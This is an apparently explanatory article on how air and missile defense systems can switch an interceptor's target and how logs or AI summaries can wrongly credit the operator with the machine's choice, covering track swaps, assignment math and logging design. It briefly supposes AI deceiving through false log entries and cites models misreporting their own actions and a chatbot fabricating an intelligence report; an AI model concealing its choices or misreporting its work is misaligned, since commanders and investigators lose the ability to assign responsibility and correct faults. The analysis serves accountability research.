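# When AI changes a weapon's target: missile defense, command and control, and the record of who chose

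## What is target re-selection, and why does it matter who is recorded as choosing?

Target re-selection means switching a weapon to a different target after a person has chosen or approved the original one. Air and missile defense is the natural place to study it, because radars and computers follow many incoming objects at once and the operator (the person who designates a target or approves an attack on it) may have only seconds to act. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate air defense systems. They also quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that, given the reaction times involved, there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence.

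A hypothetical engagement shows where the trouble lies.

1. Two missiles approach. Missile A is heading for a town and missile B for an airfield.
2. The operator designates A, and the system assigns an interceptor, a missile that destroys other missiles, to it.
3. The software recalculates, rates B as the better use of the interceptor, and sends it at B. Nothing on the operator's screen announces the change.
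4. The interceptor destroys B. Missile A hits the town.
5. The log reads "operator selected B".

The weapon went to a target that no person had approved, and the operator was then recorded as having chosen it. Either problem can occur without the other. An investigator who has only the log will ask the operator why he left the town undefended, even though he made no such choice.

### From detection to engagement

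Military writers call the steps that end in an attack the "kill chain". In *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, Bath (2020) describes the version aboard US warships and groups its parts under "detect", "control" and "engage".

Detection produces tracks. Bath defines a track as all the information a combat system holds about one object: its position and velocity, its class (aircraft, cruise missile, debris), its type within that class and, where applicable, whether it is friend or foe. A track is an estimate, which the computer revises as new measurements come in. Bath writes that each track "should correspond to one physical object", but this can fail when several targets fly close together and the software has difficulty matching radar measurements to targets.

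People and machines refer to a track by its track number, a label that doesn't describe the object. A US Army report format on Army Study Guide, an unofficial site for soldiers, puts the number on its own line, apart from the lines for identity, position and heading. Everyone using the number has to mean the same object by it. One of Bath's measures of a good air picture is that all participants should hold the same track number, position and identity for each object. He explains that this is hard because ships and aircraft from different periods follow different rules for numbering tracks, and the networks between them deliver some data late and lose some altogether. If the number 4127 moves from missile A to missile B, an order to attack 4127 becomes an order to attack B, even though its wording hasn't changed.

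In the control stage, the system compares each track with "doctrine", a set of rules that sets in advance how it will respond to sensor data. This comparison leads to a decision to engage, then a choice of weapon and a launch time. The launch schedule keeps changing as sensors report new data and more targets appear, and the calculation that pairs interceptors with incoming objects may change too.

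An engagement begins in the launcher, where the combat system gives the missile a shared clock and coordinate frame. After launch, some missiles guide themselves, while others receive target data or steering commands over a radio link. Near the end of the flight, the missile's own seeker, usually a radar or infrared sensor, has to find the target before the missile can home in on it. Target B could therefore replace target A in the calculation before launch, in the data sent to the missile in flight, or during the seeker's last few seconds of search.

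A target can be wrong without having been re-selected. If the screen shows an airliner as a hostile aircraft and the operator approves an attack on it, he has been misled about what the object is, but the weapon still flies at the object he approved.

### Designation, approval and the loop

Designating a target means picking it out for attack, while approving means agreeing to an attack that a person or a system has proposed. These steps can happen at different times. In the counter-drone sequence in The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, tracks are first assigned to particular weapons, then a final check of classification and identity leads to approval, and the weapon receives its engagement order after that. Software may therefore have designated the target before any person approves the attack, and there is still time after approval for the target to change.

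A weapon with a human "in the loop" cannot attack until a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" can attack unless a person stops it in time. The US Patriot and Aegis air defense systems have automatic on-the-loop modes (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). Engineers built those modes for raids too large for people to handle unaided.

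Writers do not all draw the line in the same place. Bode and Watts adapt a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- people deliberate about each specific target before an attack;
- people choose from a list that a program suggests;
- a program picks the target and needs a person's approval;
- a program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto;
- a program picks and attacks with no person involved.

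They label the middle step "on the loop" because the person is only reacting to the machine's choice. Work's description would put it in the loop, because the weapon waits for a person to act, and that meaning is more useful for questions about approval. Both arrangements depend on the operator knowing which object the weapon will attack. If an operator in the loop approves an attack on target A and the weapon switches to target B without notice, it attacks B with nobody in the loop, because the approval covered only A. An operator on the loop cannot veto the attack on B without knowing about it.

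Saying that "the operator chose" a target is a simplification. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and found that target selection in NATO operations runs through several phases and levels of command. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the process formally starts, and staffs then develop, vet and rank individual targets. She studied planned campaigns, and a crew facing an incoming missile has no time for most of this. But someone still wrote the doctrine that the crew's system runs on, so a good record would have to show that person's part as well as the operator's.

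### Four ways a target can change

Whether a change of target is scandalous or routine depends on what the operator ordered, what he was told, and what the log preserves. Four guarantees are at stake: control of the attack, knowledge of it while it happens, the ability to assign responsibility afterwards, and the ability to find and correct a fault.

| How the target changes | Control | Knowledge | Responsibility | Correction |
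|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered it in advance | Holds, within the order | General only | Holds | Holds |
| The system announces it and the operator approves | Holds, given time to judge | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Silent substitution, honest log | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Silent substitution, log names the operator | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Re-selection under an advance order is old and legal under US policy. Work's example is the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It flies to a group of vehicles that a person has selected and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armored vehicle by itself within seconds. Work argues that it would be absurd to have forty people watch forty munitions, and that a person who approves an attack on a group has approved the destruction of anything in it. In missile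 defense, the equivalent might be an order to take the next missile bound for the same town if another interceptor destroys A first. This argument seems right, but it depends heavily on the operator having understood the order. Bode and Watts include understanding how the system picks its targets among their conditions for meaningful human control, the contested standard under which people must have real and not just formal control over force. It is hard to describe a re-selection rule as the operator's order if it is deep in the software settings and he has never seen it.

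When the system announces the change and waits, the operator can decide again. Existing work describes such designs, in which a controller reviews the situation at points partway through an attack and then stops, continues or alters the plan. These designs are weak when time is short. Bode and Watts found that a requirement for approval can shrink in practice to a brief chance to object once the system runs at machine speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave a similar warning about AI targeting in general at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. A log of such an engagement could accurately record that the operator approved B, yet an investigator could learn very little from it about whether he had used any judgment.

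Silent substitution gives the operator no chance to exercise judgment. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people who call for a human in the loop usually have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov could see the warning he doubted, but the operator in the scenario sees the attack on A that he asked for and has no reason to question it. If the log accurately shows that he designated A and that the software moved the interceptor to B four seconds later, an inquiry can clear him and direct engineers to the right code, though neither helps the town.

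A false log misleads the inquiry after an attack, though it makes the attack itself no worse. Investigators start from a choice that nobody made, and if the operator says he picked A, he has only his word against the record. Work's principles require commanders to act when they have evidence that a weapon is behaving contrary to expectation, but a log that records every odd target as a human decision contains no such evidence. The unit may then retrain the operator and put the same software back on duty the next day.

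### What follows from the wrong name

A dispute from the 2026 war with Iran shows why it matters who is recorded as choosing a target. A US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, and critics quickly blamed AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign instead blamed the people who compile target lists. They said analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the targeting database.

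That account does not involve a weapon changing its target, but it shows why the record matters. If software picked the school, the obvious response is to restrict the software. If people working from stale information picked it, more machine comparison of satellite images might have saved the children, as Albergotti argues. His account rests largely on unnamed sources and does not settle the matter. Anyone choosing between these nearly opposite remedies needs a record of which steps people took and which the machine took.

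### One log entry, several causes

When a log falsely records "operator selected B", a reader cannot tell from that line alone whether the cause was an error or a design choice. An error could occur if the tracks of A and B cross and the software swaps their numbers, so that the log attaches the operator's choice to the wrong object. Alternatively, a programmer might create a single target field, label it "operator selection", and have the software fill it with whatever the interceptor finally attacked. The entry would then be false every time the target changed, even though nobody meant to mislead anyone.

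The false entry could also be deception by an AI system, which would produce it to hide its own choice in service of some goal acquired in training. This explanation is the most alarming and the one the log line supports least, since the more ordinary causes would produce the same entry. Investigators would need raw sensor recordings to identify a track swap, and design documents and code to identify the mislabelled field. For deception, they would want repeated tests showing that the false entries appear when concealment benefits the system and disappear when it does not.

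Work lists causes that an inquiry into an unintended attack on noncombatants should consider, including faulty design, operator error, malfunction, and hacking or spoofing by an adversary. An intruder could also produce the same entry by altering the log. The list does not include software that misreports its own choices, though Work says it is incomplete.

### Has it happened?

As of early October 2026, there is no known publicly documented case in which a weapon system silently replaced an operator's target and the record then showed the replacement as the operator's choice. This offers only limited reassurance, because military targeting material is highly restricted, as Ekelhof notes, and a false entry would look like an ordinary human decision to anyone who read it.

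The closest cases in recent news involve machines choosing targets where no person had designated one. In January 2026 a drone from BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA program flew over a Swedish test range, found several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. People had set the mission's limits, a pilot stood by, and the drone did what it was built to do. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian developer's claim that ten drones attacked Russian soldiers on their own after losing their communications link. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian commanders concluded that this drone had guided itself, because the wreck held an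 Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna. If they are right, nobody could have redirected it in flight, but there is no sign that it abandoned a target a person had given it.

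## How do missile-defense systems choose and change targets?

A missile-defense system can change its target at three points. Its tracking software can confuse two objects, its assignment calculation can redirect the interceptor to a different threat, or the interceptor's seeker can home in on the wrong object at the end of its flight. Only the assignment calculation weighs one target against another. Tracking and seeker errors are closer to mistaken identity, though they can do just as much harm to people on the ground if a missile gets through.

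### When tracks get mixed up

Tracking software uses past radar measurements to predict where each object will be next, and it usually adds a new measurement to the track with the closest predicted position. This is reliable while objects are far apart. When missiles A and B fly close together, a measurement of B may be closer to the predicted position of A, which can cause several errors.

- Two tracks can merge, so that one symbol on the screen covers both missiles. If the operator designates it, the order doesn't settle which missile he means. When the missiles separate again, the software has to give the old track number to one of them and a new number to the other.
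- One track can split, so that a single missile appears as two. The system may then spend a second interceptor on a missile that already has one.
- Two tracks can swap, which moves the operator's order from A to B along with the track number, as in the earlier example of track 4127.

A swap is especially hard to catch because the assignment doesn't change. Even a system that reported every change of assignment would not report a swap.

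Militaries have not solved this problem. The Defense Innovation Unit buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and its solicitation *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* says existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". A buyer seeking replacements has some reason to exaggerate the flaws of the tools it already owns, but it also knows them well.

Sharing data between units doesn't necessarily give a crew an accurate picture. Burger, Schadd and de Reus (2022), in *Data-Driven Behavior Modeling of an Army Ground-Based Air Defense System (AGBADS)*, used recordings from a 2021 European air and missile defense exercise that mixed real troops with simulated aircraft. The simulator held the true position and identity of every object, which a crew in a real war would not have. The data link between units carried only what sensors had observed and passed on, so positions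 could be inaccurate and the simulator's identifiers were missing.

### The assignment calculation

Once the system has its tracks, it has to work out which interceptor should go to which threat. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives a standard version, which looks like this after a change of letters:

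$$\min_{x} \; \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $j$ runs over the incoming threats, and $i$ over the types of interceptor.
- $V_j$ is the value of stopping threat $j$, for example the worth of whatever it would hit.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one interceptor of type $i$ destroys threat $j$.
- $x_{ij}$ is the number of interceptors of type $i$ sent at threat $j$. It must be a whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed the stock.
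- $\sum$ means "add up over all threats", and $\prod$ means "multiply over all types of interceptor".

The calculation can change only $x_{ij}$. An interceptor misses with probability $1 - p_{ij}$. If shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that a threat survives is the product of the miss probabilities for all the interceptors fired at it. Multiplying that chance by $V_j$ gives the expected loss from that threat, and adding these losses across all threats gives the expected loss from the whole attack. The best assignment minimizes this total.

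Each extra interceptor fired at the same threat adds less benefit than the one before. Suppose a threat has value 10 and each interceptor has a 0.6 chance of destroying it. One interceptor cuts the expected loss from 10 to 4, a reduction of 6. A second cuts it to 1.6, a reduction of only 2.4. The formula will therefore often move a second interceptor from a valuable threat to a lesser one that has no interceptor assigned.

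Solving the problem exactly can take too long. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that it is NP-complete, which in practice means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. According to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025), users typically need an answer within a few seconds. Designers of large systems often use approximate methods, which can return a good assignment that isn't the best one.

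### One interceptor, two missiles

Suppose the defenders have one interceptor left. Threat A has value 10, and the interceptor would destroy it with probability 0.6. Threat B has value 8, and the interceptor would destroy it with probability 0.9. The operator designates A.

| Value of A | Expected loss if the interceptor goes to A | Expected loss if it goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as in the system's table | 10 × 0.4 + 8 = 12.0 | 10 + 8 × 0.1 = 10.8 |
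| 15, its true value | 15 × 0.4 + 8 = 14.0 | 15 + 8 × 0.1 = 15.8 |

With the table's values, the optimiser picks B because this lowers the expected loss by 1.2. But suppose the operator knows that A is heading for a hospital that the table omits, which raises A's true value to 15. Sending the interceptor to A is then better by 1.8, so the operator was right to prefer A.

With a single interceptor, it is enough to compare the value each shot is expected to save, which is the threat's value multiplied by the kill probability. This is 6 for A and 7.2 for B. A becomes the better target once its value passes 12, because 12 × 0.6 is 7.2. The operator and the software therefore disagree about whether A is worth more than 12, and the software cannot account for a hospital that nobody entered into its data.

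The operator in this example might instead have designated A only because it appeared first on his screen. He would then have no good reason to prefer it to the optimiser's choice. The example therefore doesn't show that people generally choose better than the calculation does. But the calculation can be no better than its table of values, which someone filled in before the attack.

A small change in the estimated kill probability can also reverse the choice. If the probability for B falls below 0.75, perhaps because the missile has turned, B is worth less than 6 and the optimiser switches back to A. A drop from 0.76 to 0.74 is enough, and probably no one can estimate a kill probability that precisely in combat.

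The basic formula doesn't include the operator's choice of target, so a designer who wants that choice to count has to add it. The designer could raise the value of the designated threat, but the system could still overrule the operator when other factors outweigh that choice. Alternatively, the designer could make the designation a condition that every assignment must meet. Norkin discusses conditions of this kind, which cap the probability that a given threat survives, for targets that defenders must hit almost for certain.

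A cap of 0.4 on A would force the system to send the last interceptor there. A cap of 0.05 would leave the problem with no solution, because meeting it would take four interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.6. The software then needs a rule for what to do next. If the rule is to drop the cap and solve again, the interceptor goes to B, and the operator learns of this only if the designer programmed the software to report it.

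The system may also hold fire. One of Norkin's versions adds the cost of each weapon to the expected loss. If planners set the cost of the last interceptor at 8, on the same scale as the threats, neither A nor B justifies using it, so the operator's designated target gets no interceptor.

### Why the calculation runs again

An assignment depends on tracks, values and probabilities that change during the attack as new missiles appear, some threats turn out to be debris, and interceptors hit or miss. *Distributed Marginal Return* distinguishes static versions of the problem, which are solved once, from dynamic versions, in which the pairings are updated from round to round. In one dynamic approach, called "shoot-look-shoot", the defenders fire, check the result, and decide whether to fire again.

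Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) model this process in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*. In their model, a commander has a fixed number of shots in each round and must commit all of them before learning which threats have survived. After each round, the commander divides the next shots among the remaining threats. If the first shot at threat A destroys it, the interceptor that would have been the second shot at A can be used against threat B.

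Their paper also shows that the best division of fire depends on the commander's goal. It compares clearing all threats as quickly as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them all by a deadline, and getting the most useful shots out of a limited supply. A rule that spreads fire evenly is best for all three goals when the threats are equally hard to destroy. When some threats are harder to destroy than others, the recommended rule can change with the goal. So when a system reports a better target, that target is better for a goal someone chose in advance, which may differ from the operator's.

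When a system recalculates often and two assignments are almost equally good, small changes in the radar data can switch the interceptor from A to B and back again. Designers can prevent this by requiring a minimum improvement before the system switches. If the first assignment follows the operator's designation, this threshold also makes the system less likely to replace the target he chose. In the example, a threshold of 2 would have kept the interceptor on A, because B was better by only 1.2.

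### After launch

The system can redirect an interceptor in flight if the interceptor takes guidance by radio and still has the speed and turning ability to reach the new target. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes a commonly used design in which software assigns targets at fixed intervals, usually every one or two seconds, and each interceptor steers toward its last assigned target between updates. The software could therefore change the target of an interceptor that flies for a minute at any of 30 to 60 updates.

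The US Air Force's Golden Horde program tested a similar approach with small glide bombs, which are attack weapons rather than interceptors. The bombs exchanged data by radio and divided targets among themselves under priorities and limits that planners had loaded before the flight. In the first test, in December 2020, two bombs identified the highest-priority targets, but a faulty software load kept the targets' locations from reaching the bombs' navigation systems. The bombs flew to a fallback location instead of attacking the targets they had selected.

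In the last seconds, the interceptor's seeker takes over. A ballistic missile in space may travel with a spent rocket stage, debris and decoys meant to fool the defense. Because there is almost no air to slow it, a light decoy can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Rahman (2025), in *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence*, says the missile is separated from debris and decoys before the interceptor launches. But the seeker views the cluster from a different angle than the radar, and often with a different kind of sensor, so it has to match its picture to the radar's and then pick one object.

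Whether a wrong pick counts as target re-selection depends on what the operator approved. If he approved an attack on "the missile", the seeker was supposed to find the warhead and failed. The operator did not choose the decoy, but he ordered the search that led to it. No person could realistically approve each object at this stage, because the seeker has only seconds to choose while closing at several kilometers per second. The case is different if missiles A and B are close enough for the seeker to detect both, because the seeker could then switch from the missile the operator designated to one he had not designated.

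The Pentagon is still looking for better sensors for this job. A Defense Innovation Unit notice of 4 February asked for sensors or seekers that can tell decoys from real missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. MeriTalk describes what appears to be the same project under the name "Sensors and Seekers for Fire Control", and emphasizes low cost and accurate real-time data.

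### Automatic and manual modes

Crews of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can all choose how much the system does automatically. Patriot, a ground-based missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which the computer ranks threats and recommends engagements, but an operator has to order each launch. In automatic mode, it launches at threats that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

Aegis is the combat system on many US warships. Through its doctrine rules, the crew can require a person to act before each engagement or let the system fire by itself at anything that meets the rules. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defense. In automatic mode, it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result on its own, while in manual mode it finds and tracks the threat but waits for an operator before firing.

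A system in full automatic mode often has no human-designated target to replace. The crew of a Phalanx, for example, switches on automatic mode and leaves the choice of targets to the machine. Silent substitution can occur only after a person has picked or approved a particular object, so it is mainly a concern in the manual and semi-automatic modes, which people tend to regard as safer.

Those modes guarantee that the weapon waits for approval, but not necessarily that the approval lapses when the target changes. With the same approval button, a designer could tie the approval to one track, so that switching targets requires a new approval, or to the launch, so that the operator in effect lets the system choose the interceptor's target.

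Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defense systems and concluded that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision as machines have taken over more tasks. Patriot and Aegis have both shot down aircraft they should not have, and Bode and Watts use such accidents to argue that the supervisor's job has become "minimal but impossibly complex". A supervisor may have to judge a change of target using information the machine has already filtered and ranked.

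### What machine learning adds

None of the calculations described so far requires machine learning, and a conventional program can re-select a target. Learning systems mostly affect the information that goes into the calculation: which measurements belong to which track, what the object is, how dangerous it is, and how likely an interceptor is to hit it. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) divides the naval kill chain into 28 functions and looks for suitable AI methods for each. Assigning weapons to targets is therefore only one of many steps where AI could affect the choice of target.

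This makes the cause of a switch harder to find. Suppose a new image classifier rates missile A as a probable decoy. The value of stopping A drops, so the same assignment code that chose A yesterday now chooses B. An engineer who checks only the assignment code will find nothing wrong.

Another approach is to train a model to imitate operators. Burger and colleagues used exercise recordings of 543 missile firings, which they grouped into 317 salvos, to train models to predict when a crew would fire, how many missiles it would use and which launcher it would choose. They had trouble because the logged data differed from what the operators had perceived at the time. A model trained on such data may learn to link a crew's decision to facts the crew never had. They call the models' performance "quite reasonable", but the exercise data were classified and they could publish only a summary.

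In 2025 Autenrieb and Ostermann used a language model to assign interceptors to targets in a simulation at the German Aerospace Center. Their scenario had ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three places to defend. At each update, a program sent GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities, along with the previous assignment. The model had to reply with a target for each interceptor. Each reply took one to two seconds, and the interceptors destroyed all ten targets before any reached the defended places.

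Conventional algorithms reportedly did about as well as the language model. This supports the language model less than it seems to, because the simulation was two-dimensional, the targets did not maneuver, and the program started from an assignment made by a conventional algorithm or at random. The model was also instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so if a run began with the conventional algorithm's answer, the model could have done well by changing nothing.

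The published instructions have no field for an operator's chosen target, and there is no step in the loop where a person approves a change. The program also "clips" target numbers to the permitted range. If this has its usual meaning in programming, any number above the range is replaced with the highest permitted number. If there were only ten targets and the model assigned an interceptor to target 12, the program would order an attack on target 10, which neither the model nor any person had chosen. A later check that every target has an interceptor might catch this error, but the designers relax that requirement when interceptors are scarce.

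The paper also includes an example of a possible reply. According to its explanation, interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets, but its list of assignments is identical to the previous one. The example is an illustration, not a recorded result, so it doesn't show that the model misreported anything in the simulation. But the program acts only on the list, so if someone kept the explanation as a record, it would describe a reassignment that never happened.

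In a solicitation that closed on 24 September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked for AI software that combines radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of missile threats. New data must reach the display or be ready for a query within five seconds, preferably two. The unit wants one product that serves human operators through visual displays and other machines through direct data connections, which can drive automated command and control.

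A missile moving at 2 kilometers per second, the speed Rahman uses in his simulation, covers 10 kilometers in five seconds. If a system with a five-second delay fed an assignment program that updated every one or two seconds, the assignment could change several times before the operator saw the data behind the first change. The solicitation requires confidence scores, transparent reasoning and a record of where data came from, which would help someone reconstruct a change in assignment afterwards, but companies have yet to demonstrate such a product.

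Defense companies are also working to bring AI into air and missile defense. Military Times reported in September 2026 that Northrop Grumman had announced a partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July for this purpose, and that BAE and Scale AI had also teamed up. The announcements include little about whether AI would be allowed to change a target.

The open literature contains little evidence that AI improves missile defense overall. Rahman concludes that AI-based systems clearly outperform conventional ones, but his comparison uses error rates that he assumed, such as a false-positive rate of 0.5 for the AI system and 0.15 for the conventional one. His results therefore cannot be used to predict how a real system would perform.

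### The case for automatic reassignment

The strongest reason to let a machine change targets is that people may be too slow. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, modeled how much time an incoming threat leaves for each step of the kill chain. They had people make decisions alone under low stress and with AI assistance under moderate stress, and fully automated the decision under high stress. They left timing human decisions and simulating multiple engagements to future work, so their model supports automation for fast threats more directly than for mass attacks.

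In a mass attack, ten interceptors can be assigned to ten threats, one each, in more than 3.6 million ways, and the best assignment may change whenever a threat disappears or a new one arrives. An operator can judge whether one threat matters more than another, but he can't compare millions of combinations in a few seconds. If he insists on approving each change, some interceptors will probably get their new targets too late to turn toward them.

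Interceptors are also scarce. Military Times describes a perpetual shortage of expensive ones such as those used by Patriot, so a wasted shot may leave a town undefended later. A strict ban on re-selection would waste shots on missiles that another interceptor had already destroyed, which an operator is very unlikely to want.

These are good arguments for reassigning quickly, but not for doing so without telling the operator. Notifying the operator needn't delay the switch, although a crew in a mass attack could receive more notices than it can read. Designers could reduce the load by letting the system reassign freely when the original target is gone, and requiring a prominent warning or a new approval before it abandons a live target that a person designated. In the worked example, this would give the operator a chance to keep the interceptor on A, but he would still need enough time to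 act and a reason to trust what he knew about the hospital over the machine's figures.

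## How could a record name the operator for a machine's choice?

A log can be wrong about who chose a target even if no one meant to falsify it. The software that switches an interceptor from one threat to another may also write the log entry for the switch, and programmers decided long before the attack what that entry could contain. The five cases below use invented log entries. In each, missile A is heading for a town and missile B for an airfield. The operator picks A, but the interceptor destroys B.

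### A track number that moves

```
14:02:07  operator 3  APPROVE    track 4127
14:02:11  system      LAUNCH     track 4127
14:02:39  system      DESTROYED  track 4127
```

Track number 4127 belonged to missile A when the operator approved the attack. Two seconds later the missiles crossed, and the tracking software gave the number to missile B. An investigator who reads the log will conclude that the system attacked the target the operator approved, because the log doesn't record which missile the number referred to at each moment. A reassigned track number also added to the confusion aboard the USS Vincennes before it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

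Nobody chose B in this case. Blaming the assignment program would be as wrong as blaming the operator, because both used a label that no longer identified the original target.

### Software under the operator's login

```
14:02:07  user=op3  DESIGNATE  threat A
14:02:11  user=op3  DESIGNATE  threat B
```

The operator entered the first line and the assignment program entered the second. The program ran inside his session and used the same command as his console, so the log attached his name to both. On ordinary computers, too, a program that a person starts usually runs with that person's permissions, and the log shows that person's account. If a crew shares one login over a shift, the name may belong to someone who had left the room.

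These lines are persuasive because they include the original choice. They suggest that the operator changed his mind, which operators sometimes do for good reasons. The time between the two choices might show that a program made the second one, because a person could plausibly choose again after four seconds but not after 40 milliseconds.

### Silence stored as approval

```
14:02:11  system  PROPOSE  threat B, veto within 5 s
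14:02:16  system  STATUS   threat B  APPROVED
14:02:17  system  LAUNCH   threat B
```

Here the system announced the change, so this isn't silent substitution. The operator had five seconds to object and did nothing. He may have agreed, or he may have been reading about another missile. The programmer gave the status field only two values, "approved" and "rejected", and the software entered "approved" when the time ran out. Someone compiling a report the next day will probably write that the operator approved the change.

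The launch may have been proper, since a commander who puts a weapon in an on-the-loop mode accepts that it will fire if nobody objects. The word in the log is still false, but adding a third value, "no response", would be an easy fix.

### An overwritten designation

```
at 14:02:07  engagement 88  selected_by=op3  target=A
at 14:02:11  engagement 88  selected_by=op3  target=B
```

These are two states of the same database row, and after 14:02:11 only the second exists. The program changed the target but not the name beside it. One row per engagement works for a crew's display, which needs only the current target, but it makes a bad record because the change erases A. An operator who insists that he picked A has no entry to point to.

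### A summary written by AI

```
14:02:07  op3                 DESIGNATE  threat A
14:02:11  assignment program  REASSIGN   threat B
Summary: Operator 3 selected threat B, destroyed at 14:02:39.
```

In this case, the log is correct but the summary is wrong. A language model that condenses thousands of log lines may omit the reassignment, or describe the event as if it followed the usual pattern, in which the weapon hits the target the operator selected. Models also sometimes misreport their own actions. A commander who has to review forty engagements before morning will read the summaries but few of the logs.

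Something similar nearly caused an armed boarding in 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which summarizes their reporting, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot used classified and public material and made up the conclusion. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to put it into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely, found that AI had supplied the content, and stopped the operation.

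The account comes from four unnamed sources, and the false statement concerned a cargo, not who had chosen a target. But the report's standard format hid the machine's part in it, and officials discovered that part only by looking beyond the text. The same sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

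### A death in Iraq in 2024

A record can also leave the machine out altogether. Hehir (2026), in the opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, wrote that the Pentagon had called it impossible to determine whether AI played a part in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. The original statement concerns only one strike and one death. It appeared in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), which came from a joint investigation with The Independent.

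On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine learning from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. Maven is a Pentagon program that finds objects in images and other sensor data. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

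When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

The two answers are strictly compatible, although Airwars presents the second as an apparent contradiction of the first. An inquiry can find no sign of AI and still be unable to rule it out. But "no indication" means little if nobody looked, and none of the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments that Airwars has reviewed examined the technology behind the choice of target. The second answer could mean that no record connected Maven's output to individual strikes, or that such a record existed but the spokesperson's office couldn't find or see it. Either way,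 two years after the strike the military did not connect a death it had acknowledged to a public claim about its own software.

This is far from a false attribution. Nobody has shown that AI picked the car, and Moore described computer vision as a way to find possible threats, which comes before choosing among them. It matters because officials make firm statements about who chooses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). He may be right, but outsiders can't check if the record omits the software's contribution.

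### Separate fields for separate facts

The cheapest repair is to store separately who designated a target, who or what changed it, who approved the change and what the weapon attacked. For the worked example in the previous section, in which the software preferred B because it lowered the expected loss, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Designated | A, by operator 3, 14:02:07 |
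| Changed | A to B, by assignment program version 6.2, 14:02:11 |
| Reason for change | expected loss 10.8 instead of 12.0 |
| Approval of change | none requested |
| Engaged | B, 14:02:12 |

Published standards support part of this. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for audit entries that establish what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, and the identity of the people or other entities involved. But its control on non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents someone from denying an action, treats a person and a program acting on that person's behalf alike. That is reasonable for many office systems, but investigators of a weapon's use need to know which of the two acted.

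PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for data provenance (the history of a piece of data), fits the problem better. It distinguishes people from software agents and can express that a program acted on behalf of a person. An entry in that style could accurately and unambiguously record that the assignment program changed A to B under the authority of operator 3.

Separate fields would correct the records of the expired veto and the overwritten designation. They would help with the login problem only if the program had its own account. They would miss the track swap, because the designated and engaged tracks would both be recorded as 4127 and the "changed" field would be empty. In AI summaries, the sentence about who chose could be filled in directly from these fields using a fixed template, and a language model could draft the rest, but readers would still have to trust the fields.

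### An approval tied to one object

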